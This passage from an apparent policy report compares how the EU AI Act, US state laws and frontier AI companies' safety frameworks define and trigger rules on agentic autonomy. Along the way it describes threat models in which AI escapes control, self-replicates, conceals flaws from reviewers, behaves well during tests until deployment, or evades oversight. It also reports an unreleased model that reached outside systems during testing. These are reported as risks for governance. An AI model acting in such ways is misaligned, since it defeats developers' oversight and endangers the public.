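The transparency duties apply to any of these products that interacts with people or generates content. The rules on generated content began on 2 December 2026 for some products on sale before August 2026. All providers and deployers must also support their staff's understanding of AI, but under the amendments they no longer have to ensure that this understanding is sufficient. The Act's bans, including those on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people, have applied since February 2025.

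"Sorting" applications can mean several things. The European Commission's page of examples, *Employment*, lists categories such as "high fit" and "low fit" among the outputs of a high-risk system. Whatever its vendor called it, a tool that sorted applications into such categories would belong in the table's last row.

Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) lists risk management, data governance, transparency, human oversight and registration among the high-risk duties. The vendor must also keep technical documentation, run a quality management system and meet requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The employer, as the deployer, has its own duties. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), certain deployers must assess the effect on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system, and this duty also applies from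 2 December 2027.

These duties were originally due to begin in August 2026. The recitals to the amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cite late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for changing the Act. A company that follows the official standards is legally presumed to comply. By October 2026 the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of these standards, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). The rules for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028.

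The Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date only if their designs later change significantly. The draft guidelines, which the Commission published before the amendments became law, put that date at 2 August 2026. Vendors of AI agents frequently replace the underlying model or add tools, so most agents are unlikely to stay exempt for long. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

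### Whether a high-risk agent can comply

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. An agent drifts when its behaviour changes during use, for example because it stores memories or adjusts to feedback. The Act allows for changes that the provider anticipated, but an unanticipated change that affects compliance may be a "substantial modification", which requires a new assessment. If the provider cannot trace what changed, it cannot tell whether the change was a substantial modification, or show that the original assessment still describes the product.

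Suppose the recruitment assistant keeps notes on which candidates managers choose to interview. After a year, it has started to rank people with career breaks lower. A vendor that records the notes and regularly retests the rankings could notice this and correct it. Without those records and retests, the vendor would have only its original bias tests, which were done before the rankings changed.

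The finding covers only high-risk agents whose drift nobody can trace, so it does not imply that high-risk agents in general are illegal. A vendor could avoid the problem by switching off long-term memory or logging every change to it. The finding is based on a reading of the law rather than a test of products, and most of the technical standards the analysis relies on were still confidential drafts.

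Two other problems remain even if an agent's behaviour never drifts. Nannini and colleagues argue that limits on what an agent can access have to be enforced outside the language model. For the recruitment assistant, this would mean using ordinary software to block payments over the budget, rather than instructing the model not to make them. They also warn that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, may produce agents that evade human oversight. They say a provider's first task is to make an inventory of everything the agent does and everyone it affects.

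Gardhouse and colleagues make the broader criticism that lawmakers tacitly assumed a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale, its risks stay fairly stable and each company's role is easy to identify. Agents fit none of these assumptions well. The company that trains the model, the company that builds the agent and the employer that uses it each know different things, and perhaps none of them knows enough to prevent a failure.

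Gardhouse and colleagues find the Act's measures of performance, such as accuracy, a poor fit for agents. The vending-machine agent failed through a month of decisions, many of which might have looked reasonable on their own, rather than through one wrong answer that an accuracy test would have caught. The human oversight rules have a similar weakness, because people buy agents largely to avoid supervising each step. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that regulators have the expertise and money to monitor agents, and they urge policymakers to change course soon.

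### The case for a neutral definition

Nannini and colleagues set out the case against answering these criticisms with a special legal category for agents, which is that a technology-neutral definition stays applicable for longer. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, before language-model agents were in widespread use, and the definition adopted in 2024 covers them without amendment. A definition of "agent" from the same period could easily have described the wrong technology. Even now the Commission describes the boundary between agents and other AI as blurry and still evolving.

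A special category for agents would also need a boundary, and an interview scheduler that sends reminders could be misclassified. Companies would have a reason to add an approval button or split a product into parts to avoid the label. Under the present rules, neither change helps a vendor whose product ranks job applicants.

A definition can remain usable after the duties attached to it become outdated, much as has happened with the 1999 American definition of an electronic agent. EU lawmakers have already had to supplement their own neutral definition once. The 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, and they added one during the negotiations, with further duties for models that pose systemic risk.

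The stronger argument is therefore for keeping the definition and changing the duties. Most of Gardhouse and colleagues' criticisms concern testing, oversight and enforcement, and defining "agent" would not resolve them. Lawmakers could require better records for any high-risk system that changes during use, without deciding whether it is an agent. This requirement would still not cover the vending-machine agent, because its use is not listed in Annex III. The Commission could add uses to the annex, but a list of uses is a poor way to regulate a product sold mainly as general-purpose.

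The Commission has not proposed a separate category for AI agents. Uuk reports that members of the Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents on 16 November 2026 as a possible subject for future advice.

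## Autonomy as a trigger in safety frameworks and frontier AI laws

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules depend on what a product is for. Other rules depend on whether the AI model inside the product could contribute to a catastrophe, whatever people buy the product for. Some of these rules are laws, and others are safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves. The frameworks have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI. Almost all of the frameworks mention a model's ability to act without people, but companies have meant quite different things by it.

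### From a capability to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) follows the usual sequence:

1. OpenAI names a capability that could lead to severe harm, which means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
2. It sets thresholds. A "High" capability significantly increases an existing danger, and a "Critical" one creates a danger without precedent.
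3. Its staff run automated tests, with scores fixed in advance that suggest the model may have reached a threshold. They can follow up with slower studies, such as attacks by human experts.
4. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders make the final decision.
5. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at Critical needs them during development too.

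*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that 12 companies' policies include rules on accountability but only eight set conditions for halting development.

The definition in step 1 determines the test in step 3. Suppose the company whose model runs the recruitment assistant wants to know whether the model is dangerously autonomous. If the company fears that the model will escape and survive by itself, it could give the model some money and a rented server and see whether the model can set up a working copy of itself. If it fears that the model will speed up AI research, it could assign the model a task from the company's own research code. If it fears sabotage, it could check whether the model can hide a flaw from human reviewers. A model might do well at the research task and fail to set up the server, so its safeguards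 would depend on which test the company had chosen. None of these tests would reveal that the assistant ranks older applicants low, because the frameworks address much larger harms.

### OpenAI splits up "model autonomy"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked "model autonomy" as one of four risks, on a scale with four levels:

- **Low:** the model can take single actions when somebody explicitly tells it to.
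- **Medium:** it can chain varied actions together and acquire resources, for example by setting up a cloud server or finishing a freelance job. Some well-specified coding tasks also count.
- **High:** it can do open-ended machine-learning work on a company's real code that would be a significant step towards improving itself.
- **Critical:** it can "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction, copy itself out past current security, or do AI research entirely on its own.

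OpenAI tracked autonomy because it thought a model would need it to escape, improve itself or gather resources. It also thought autonomy would help people carry out large-scale misuse that adapts to attempts to stop it. OpenAI could not deploy a model that was still rated High after safeguards, or further develop one that was still rated Critical.

OpenAI's scale combined the ability to survive in the outside world with the ability to do AI research, though a model could have one without the other. In April 2025 OpenAI separated them and made "AI self-improvement" a tracked category with its own thresholds. A model is High if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent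 progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months.

OpenAI made "long-range autonomy" and "autonomous replication and adaptation" research categories, which have no thresholds. It defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out, "without being directed by a human", a long sequence of actions sufficient to realise a High-level threat such as a cyberattack.

OpenAI explained that a tracked risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Self-improvement qualified because it could accelerate AI progress in a way that is hard to follow. The threat models for the other two were not mature enough. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company also dropped the low and medium levels because it had not been using them.

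The change weakened some of the framework's requirements. Under the 2023 version, a model that could earn money and copy itself would have been rated Critical, and OpenAI would have had to stop developing it unless safeguards reduced the risk. Under the 2025 version, the suggested response to such a model is to make replication a tracked category, so OpenAI would write the threshold after the capability had appeared. A High rating for autonomy could also block a release, whereas the specific requirement for a High rating in self-improvement is better security.

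Autonomy still matters indirectly. The suggested response to long-range autonomy is to require a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that reaches High or Critical in a tracked category. In that report, OpenAI can argue that the model is safe because it cannot carry out tasks autonomously.

Autonomy is also part of the cybersecurity thresholds. In *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026), OpenAI announced Astra, the first model it had placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run because an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*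 (2026).

These events partly support OpenAI's decision, since the cybersecurity threshold identified a dangerous model without a separate autonomy category. But the model had escaped during testing, before any decision to release it, and the long-range autonomy category was meant for studying how far a model will go unsupervised. OpenAI said in August that it was preparing another version of the framework. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published one, so the April 2025 wording still applies.

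### Anthropic measures the pace of research

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, also treated replication as a warning sign. GovAI explains that the policy set capability levels and committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. In October 2024 the company stopped using replication as a threshold, added a threshold for AI research, and made general autonomy a checkpoint for more testing. In March 2025, according to AI for Less Suffering's *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic split the research threshold into one level for automating entry-level research and another for dramatically speeding up progress.

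Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since July 2026, has two thresholds that involve autonomy. One, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge", so that they could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. This threshold depends on what people let a system do as well as on what it can do. The same model could cross it when used inside Anthropic, where it might tamper with its successors' training, but not when used as a recruitment assistant at a small business.

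The other threshold is automated research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost. It will also do so if it observes or expects "double the rate of progress", plausibly because of automation and on a trend likely to accelerate further.

Doubling the rate of AI progress means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, AI development becomes 3 × 3 = 9 times as effective. At double the rate, it would have to become 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective in a year. Doubling every researcher's output would not necessarily achieve this.

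Anthropic tests only for AI research, although its threshold also names energy, robotics and weapons development. It chose AI research because it probably suits current models and is easier to assess, and because faster AI progress could quickly bring on the other dangers. Ease of measurement has therefore influenced what counts as dangerous autonomy at both Anthropic and OpenAI. A model that could copy itself onto rented servers and pay for them with freelance work would apparently cross neither company's threshold if it were a poor researcher and had no access to anything sensitive.

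On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the automated research threshold. It based this decision on what it expected from future models rather than on its current ones. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement on the company's policy page, and noted that in a document dated the day before, the company's newest model was not considered to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the document concerns a single model, while the filing concerns the company's overall pace.

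METR, an outside nonprofit, had already questioned an earlier assessment. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low but called it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, figures in the unredacted report implied that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of the required 2. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

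A threshold based on expectations has the advantage of taking effect early, since benchmark results arrive only after the research that produced them, but outsiders cannot check such a threshold. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from passing on the forecasts for future models, and the filing does not specify which models the company meant.

Crossing the threshold also no longer requires a pause. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, complete logs of its critical AI development, AI monitoring of both staff and models, and published risk reports with outside review. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry but states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because it argues that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. The argument is serious, but the most important autonomy threshold in the policy now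 triggers research and reporting more than restraint.

### Google DeepMind drops its autonomy domain

Google DeepMind's framework changed in a similar way. In May 2024 it treated autonomy as a separate domain, alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*. The autonomy threshold concerned a model that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of itself. By February 2025 the company had reorganised its thresholds around misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real goals, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*.

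The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* added machine-learning research as a risk family alongside misuse and misalignment. The research thresholds concern models that substantially accelerate AI development or automate the work of research teams. That version also made "agency" and "tool use" cross-cutting capabilities, which evaluators consider when assessing any risk. This makes sense because an agent is more dangerous in biology if it can use laboratory equipment, and in cybersecurity if it can use a command line. But cross-cutting capabilities have no thresholds, so no level of agency triggers a safeguard by itself.

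The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), covers severe risks from the "high-impact capabilities of frontier AI models". It merges misalignment with machine-learning research and adds "tracked capability levels" to help the company spot possible risks at an additional capability level. Google DeepMind (2025) says its changes are meant to reserve the strictest governance for the most critical threats. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review in a frontier-risk newsletter, considers the update an improvement but criticises its thin governance section and its reliance on the company's own judgement.

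### Systemic risk in the EU

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model needs "high-impact capabilities" to count as posing systemic risk. The Act presumes a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, and it states that factors such as "the level of autonomy or tool use of the model can be decisive" in that decision.

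The compute test applies automatically, whereas the Commission has to investigate a model's autonomy. Because of this second route, the developer of a small model that is unusually good at using tools may still be subject to the duties.

Once a model is in this class, autonomy affects what its provider has to examine. The Code of Practice tells providers to consider the model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents when they assess and reduce risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for the Code's four dangers: cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control includes much of what OpenAI moved out of its tracked categories in 2025, so a company can drop a threshold from its voluntary framework and still have to assess a similar danger elsewhere.

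### California and New York

The main duties in California's SB 53 (in force since January 2026) and New York's RAISE Act (effective 1 January 2027) fall on companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These duties apply whether or not the model is an agent.

By a common estimate, Meta's Llama 3.1 is above the EU's threshold for training compute but below California's. The estimate is 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 4 × 10^25 operations, or about four times the EU's threshold and less than half of California's.

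The state laws refer to autonomy in their definitions of harm. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The incident may involve a model that, without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. It may also involve a model evading the control of its developer or user. New York's definition of harm also refers to conduct without meaningful human involvement.

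This design avoids arguments over which products are agents, but the autonomy wording doesn't extend the laws to companies that the size tests exclude. The vendor of the recruitment assistant could build a highly autonomous product on another company's model and have no obligations under either law. The wording can also cause disputes after an incident. If an employee approved each stage of an attack without understanding it, the developer could argue that the model had meaningful human oversight, and the outcome would depend on what "meaningful" means.

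### The proposal to ban some long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that governance should address AI systems that nobody can test safely. It focuses on the long-term planning agent, an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer one plan over another when it expects that plan to serve a given goal better over a long time. The main example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to pursue distant goals.

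Michael Cohen set out the reasoning on a Center for AI Policy podcast. A very capable agent of this kind would be good at securing reward, and the surest way to do that is to take control of how people deliver it and remove anyone who might interfere. Testing cannot rule this out. An agent given a real chance to escape during a test may take it, while a capable agent given a fake one may notice and behave well until deployment. Years of successful tests on weaker agents would then be little evidence of how the first agent able to recognise a test would behave.

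The proposed trigger would therefore apply before testing. Regulators would treat a system as "dangerously capable" if its developer trained it with enough resources that it might have dangerous capabilities, and would prohibit long-term planning agents in that class. To set the threshold, they would list the capabilities an agent needs to escape control and estimate the resources and training needed to produce them. Systems that only imitate people would be exempt, because Cohen thinks even an excellent imitator would not pursue goals with more than human skill.

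Cohen concedes that the ban would catch some harmless systems and that some long-term planning agents could be "magnificent", but nobody yet knows how to tell which ones. That uncertainty could reasonably justify banning the whole class if regulators could identify it, but today's language models only partly fit the definition. They learn mainly by imitating text and are then trained with reinforcement learning, and Cohen called the result a "kind of unholy hybrid". In 2024, Cohen considered them weak reinforcement learners. As companies use more reinforcement learning, the exemption covers fewer of the leading models, and a regulator would have to decide how much of it brings a model under the ban.

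Cohen said some academics dismiss the argument as speculation or reply that other problems worry them more. Neither response refutes it. A better objection is that the argument assumes an agent that cares about reward itself, and training may not produce one. The proposal also uses computing power to estimate capability, a measure Cohen himself called crude.

### What each trigger misses

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) discusses that last weakness. An agent can gain much of its ability after training by using more computation to search through possible plans. Counting this computation as well would not solve the problem, because several copies can search in parallel, results from one run can feed into another, and an agent that keeps learning has no clear line between training and use.

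Osogami would instead limit how many actions an agent may take in a row without human involvement. If experience shows that every sequence of, say, 99 actions carries very low risk, regulators could allow 100. The proposal makes the strong assumption that developers have already excluded individually harmful actions. A count also treats all actions alike, so a recruitment assistant that sends 10,000 interview reminders would exceed the limit, while an agent that empties a bank account in one transfer would stay within it.

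| Trigger | When someone can check it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before or during training | Smaller models that gain ability from tools or longer reasoning |
| Capability | After tests | Abilities that testers fail to bring out or that a model conceals |
| Autonomy | In tests, or from records of use | Dangerous information that a person acts on |
| Deployment | At release | Models that only the developer uses |

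The deployment gap matters most for the companies with the strongest models, because they use those models to write code and do research before selling them. All three frameworks now address it. OpenAI's covers "significant agents deployed only internally" if they substantially advance the state of the art. Google DeepMind extended its research thresholds because "large-scale internal deployments can also pose risk", as quoted by AI for Less Suffering. Anthropic's framework requires its risk reports to cover certain internal models, including any it uses for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". SB 53 also requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use. The AI Act is weaker here because its duties for models mostly depend on a provider placing one on the market.

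Even an internal-use trigger can come too late, as it did when an unreleased OpenAI model got out during a test. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI has since proposed limits that several companies would share, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Developers would judge when a model reaches a limit partly by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text.

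Perplexity would reflect improvements in algorithms, which a count of operations ignores, and developers can measure it before giving a model any tools. But predicting text is different from acting, and two models with the same perplexity could behave very differently after reinforcement learning. OpenAI would therefore use it alongside other tests, and has not yet proposed an exact limit. Anthropic is considering a trigger that does not depend on a single model. It plans to publish a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

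## Degrees of agency or a yes-or-no label

A law on AI agents can impose a duty only on systems that count as agents, or it can make the duty grow with a system's agenticness. Suppose a law requires vendors to record what their software does. Under a yes-or-no label, the vendor of the recruitment assistant must keep every record the law lists if the assistant counts as an agent, and none if it doesn't. Under a graded rule, the vendor might keep a simple log for a version that only suggests a shortlist, and a full record of every email and payment for a version that sends emails and makes purchases by itself. A version that runs unattended for weeks might also need live monitoring.

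### One line or several

A yes-or-no label is easier to apply. A vendor can find out before launch whether the law covers its product, and an inspector with a thousand products has only one question to answer about each. Legislatures accept crude cutoffs elsewhere for the same reason. Some 17-year-olds know more about politics than some adults, but most countries set the voting age at 18 because testing every voter would be expensive and easy to abuse.

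The drawback of a yes-or-no label is that all the duties start at a single line. Suppose the duties for agents cost a vendor €200,000 a year. A vendor whose product is just over the line would save money by spending anything less than that to get back under it, perhaps by adding an approval button that managers press without checking what they are approving. If the law spread the same duties evenly over five levels, moving down one level would save only €40,000 a year, so fewer redesigns would be worth their cost.

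A yes-or-no label also treats very different products alike. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) warns that rules without gradations will either burden harmless agents or leave dangerous gaps in oversight. An agent that chooses its own steps may need much more supervision than one that follows a fixed workflow.

Businesses in UK regulators' discussions of agentic AI also wanted degrees rather than a "blunt, binary label", according to the DRCF (2026). They wanted duties to depend on what a system does, how much autonomy it has and where people use it, so an agent in finance might face stricter rules than a general office agent. These firms would bear the cost of any new duties and may expect graded ones to be lighter. Still, they were asking regulators to give up a simple dividing line, which suggests that they value certainty less than one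 might expect.

A graded rule requires someone to measure agenticness, and vendors and regulators can dispute each boundary between levels. The rule is practical only if the measurements are good enough to settle most of those disputes.

### What the graded proposals measure

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, avoid a yes-or-no definition. They list four characteristics that make a system more agentic, particularly in combination:

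- **Underspecification:** how far it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so.
- **Directness of impact:** how far it affects the world with no person in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** how far it behaves as if its designers had built it to achieve a measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far it makes decisions that depend on one another, or predictions over a long period.

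Someone who uses a search engine for a literature review has to type the queries, read the papers and compile the notes. A more agentic system would need only the topic. Factory robots can work for long periods without an operator, but they affect only the product they are making, so Chan and colleagues describe them as autonomous without agency. Chan and colleagues wanted to help people anticipate harm, and they offer no scale or threshold that a regulator could use.

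Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a similar list in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023). They break agenticness down into the complexity of a system's goals, the complexity of its environment, its adaptability and its ability to work without supervision. They saw no clear line between agents and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Their examples compare pairs of systems, such as a program that plays every board game expertly and one that plays only chess, where the first can handle more complex environments. Such comparisons rank two systems, but a trigger also needs to specify how much complexity is enough.

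Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profile systems by scoring four properties from 0 to 5: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Efficacy depends on both how much a system can change its environment and what kind of environment it is. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both get 3 for autonomy. But AlphaGo gets only 1 for efficacy, because it can affect nothing except a game, while Claude gets 3. A trigger based on autonomy alone would treat the two alike.

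A system's profile can change when a developer adds a tool, gives it a memory or releases it to millions of users, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel favour regular reassessment. They leave developing reliable metrics to future work and do not say who should do the measuring.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. It distinguishes this from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention. A program that runs calculations in the background all day, with a calculator as its only tool, has high autonomy but little agency. The paper's five levels of autonomy describe the user's role, from an operator who directs the work to an observer who can only watch the agent or switch it off.

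A developer would apply to an outside body, such as a government institute, a nonprofit or a company, for an "autonomy certificate". The application would include a working agent and evidence that the agent stays at or below a certain level of autonomy. The outside body would run its own tests and certify the highest level at which the agent may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. If the developer later added a tool, it would have to renew the certificate.

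To find an agent's level, the tester first lets it attempt a set of tasks alone. If it reaches a target score, it is at level 5. If it fails, the tester involves a user more in each round until the agent reaches the target. The user first approves or rejects the agent's actions, as at level 4, and then gives advice, as at level 3.

Using this test as a regulatory trigger could assign duties wrongly, because the test also measures competence. Suppose two versions of the recruitment assistant both send rejections without asking anyone. One handles 95 of 100 applications correctly and the other 70. With a target of 90, the better version is at level 5, while the worse one gets a lower level because it needs human help to reach the target. If duties rose with the level, the vendor of the worse version would have fewer duties. A regulator would need to record whether the agent waits for permission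 separately from how well it performs without help.

Some organisations may rate their own agents. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which covers agents built for internal use, adopts Feng's levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. Self-rating is quicker than applying to an outside body, but it lets an organisation choose the level for its own agents, and the organisation has a reason to choose a low one.

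The UK regulators' foresight paper of March 2026 also cites Feng and colleagues, but its five levels describe the role of the AI service instead of the user's:

| Level | User's role (Feng and colleagues) | AI service's role (DRCF) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Tool, which does only what the user asks at that moment |
| 2 | Collaborator | Assistant, which plans a few steps and leaves execution to the user |
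| 3 | Consultant | Operator, which completes a limited workflow once authorised |
| 4 | Approver | Collaborator, which starts and coordinates work but needs approval for high-impact decisions |
| 5 | Observer | Autonomous actor, which manages resources and improves itself with little help |

A contract or statute that required "collaborator-level controls" would have to specify which scale it meant, because different scales put "collaborator" at different levels. It is level 2 for Feng and colleagues and level 4 for the DRCF. It is level 3 on an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues (2023), which *Defining AI Agents* (2026) also covers.

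The DRCF places most products in use at the assistant or operator level. The recruitment assistant fits both, because it waits for a manager before rejecting anyone but buys adverts by itself. A regulator could give it the higher level, but the rejections would then fall under rules meant for unsupervised work. Assigning a level to each function instead would require more measurements. The paper does not have to choose between these options, because no UK law depends on the levels.

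### Scoring three systems

Even with reliable scores, a regulator would need a rule for combining them. The table gives three systems invented scores from 0 to 1 on the four properties that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use. The dam controller opens floodgates when the water reaches a set height, and engineers do everything else. The thermostat is fully autonomous, and its effect on one room is small enough to round down to zero.

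| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dam controller | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Recruitment assistant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Thermostat | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

If duties begin at an average score of 0.5, the rule covers the recruitment assistant but misses the dam controller, whose failure could flood a town, because its three low scores pull the average down despite the high one. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would cover the dam controller, but also every system that scores 0.4 on everything.

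A rule based on the highest score, with a threshold of 0.8, covers the dam controller, the thermostat and presumably millions of similar thermostats, but not the recruitment assistant.

The regulator could instead require several properties together, in line with Chan and colleagues' emphasis on combinations. A rule that requires at least 0.5 on three of the four properties would exclude the thermostat and cover the recruitment assistant. But it would again miss the dam controller, as well as a share-trading program with 1.0 for autonomy, 1.0 for efficacy, 0.4 for goal complexity and 0.2 for generality. The vendor of the recruitment assistant could avoid the rule by simplifying the product until its goal complexity and generality fell to 0.4, even if the product still rejected the same applicants.

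A rule could get all four cases right if duties began when efficacy reached 0.8, or when autonomy and efficacy both reached 0.5. But such a rule is easy to write after seeing the cases, and it might fail on a fifth system. It also depends heavily on efficacy, which is hard to score. Under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme, a system with only minor effects gets 3 out of 5 for efficacy if it acts directly on the physical world. Applied literally, the scheme would give the thermostat 0.6 for efficacy, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, and the rule would cover the thermostat. If the thermostat also got the minimum of 1 out of 5 for its goal and for its single skill, its average would rise to (1.0 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2) ÷ 4 = 0.5, the same as the recruitment assistant's.

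Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe their efficacy scores as initial guidance that needs refinement and do not combine the four properties into a total. They match each property to a different kind of oversight: continuous monitoring for highly autonomous systems, safety measures for those that act on the physical world, and more advanced checks for those with complex goals. This is better than averaging the scores, because the dam controller would need the safety measures whatever its other scores. But the thermostat would also need continuous monitoring under this approach, so at least that requirement should have a second condition, such as a minimum level of possible harm.

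### Autonomy as a change of structure

The main objection to all these scales is that autonomy is not a quantity. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) compares eleven legal, policy and industry descriptions of agentic AI with technical documents from six developers, and calls the idea of levels a fallacy. It argues that a language model becomes an agent when a developer puts it in a loop with tools. On this view, a chatbot without the loop is not an agent, however little anyone supervises it, while even a small, old model is highly agentic if it has the loop and permission to change a database.

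Osmond and Jego also argue that levels create a safe harbour just below the threshold. If regulators define agentic AI as level 4 or 5, a level 3 system is not covered, although it already has the loop and the tools that make agents risky. One description they examined, from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has a similar effect. It reserves "agentic AI" for a system that coordinates several agents, so a single agent with access to a company's bank account would not qualify. The description has no legal force, but a law that copied it would leave out many of the agents now in use.

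Osmond and Jego are right that the loop makes a real difference, and it would suit a yes-or-no test because an inspector can look for it in the code and a vendor cannot remove it by rewriting an advert. But one system with a loop might check a calendar and stop after three steps, while another might spend a company's money until somebody intervenes. Osmond and Jego trace the risk to developers' decisions about tools, data and limits, all of which can vary by degree. Their proposed definition also requires "minimal human intervention once objectives are set", which is a matter of degree too.

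Any threshold creates a safe harbour, including a yes-or-no test. If duties began with the loop, the vendor of the recruitment assistant could make a manager click "next" before each step and argue that the software no longer ran in a loop. Light duties that start early and increase would reduce this problem. Every system with a loop and tools might have to keep a log. One that can send messages or spend money might also need limits that ordinary software enforces, and one that affects thousands of people might need outside testing. An interview scheduler would then have few duties, and a small redesign would not free the recruitment assistant from all its duties.

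Attaching a duty to an action instead of the whole system also softens the boundary. The DRCF recommends clear thresholds for when an agent must ask a person before it proceeds. An employer could let the recruitment assistant buy adverts for up to €100 and require approval for anything more expensive, without deciding what level of agent the assistant is.

The objection is partly right. Some duties, such as getting a licence before sale, either apply or don't, and vendors will design products to fall just below the line. Products on either side of it may be almost equally risky. Feng and colleagues, for example, consider an agent that can earn money alone similar in risk to one that needs a single approval first.

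Testing for a loop would also miss some of the harms that matter most here. A version of the recruitment assistant that scored each CV once and stopped would have no loop or tools, but applicants with low scores might still never get an interview. A law on hiring should therefore cover it whether or not it counts as an agent.

### Graded triggers in existing rules

Apart from rules on road vehicles, which often refer to the SAE levels of driving automation, no binding rule appears to increase duties step by step as systems become more agentic. Three existing rules come close to doing so, in different ways. Osmond and Jego also found no widely adopted legal definition of agentic AI.

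According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, the Commission weighs autonomy alongside the training data, the number of users and other factors when it decides whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk under the EU AI Act. It can treat these factors as matters of degree and doesn't need a formula for combining them. But the outcome is still a yes-or-no decision on whether to designate the model.

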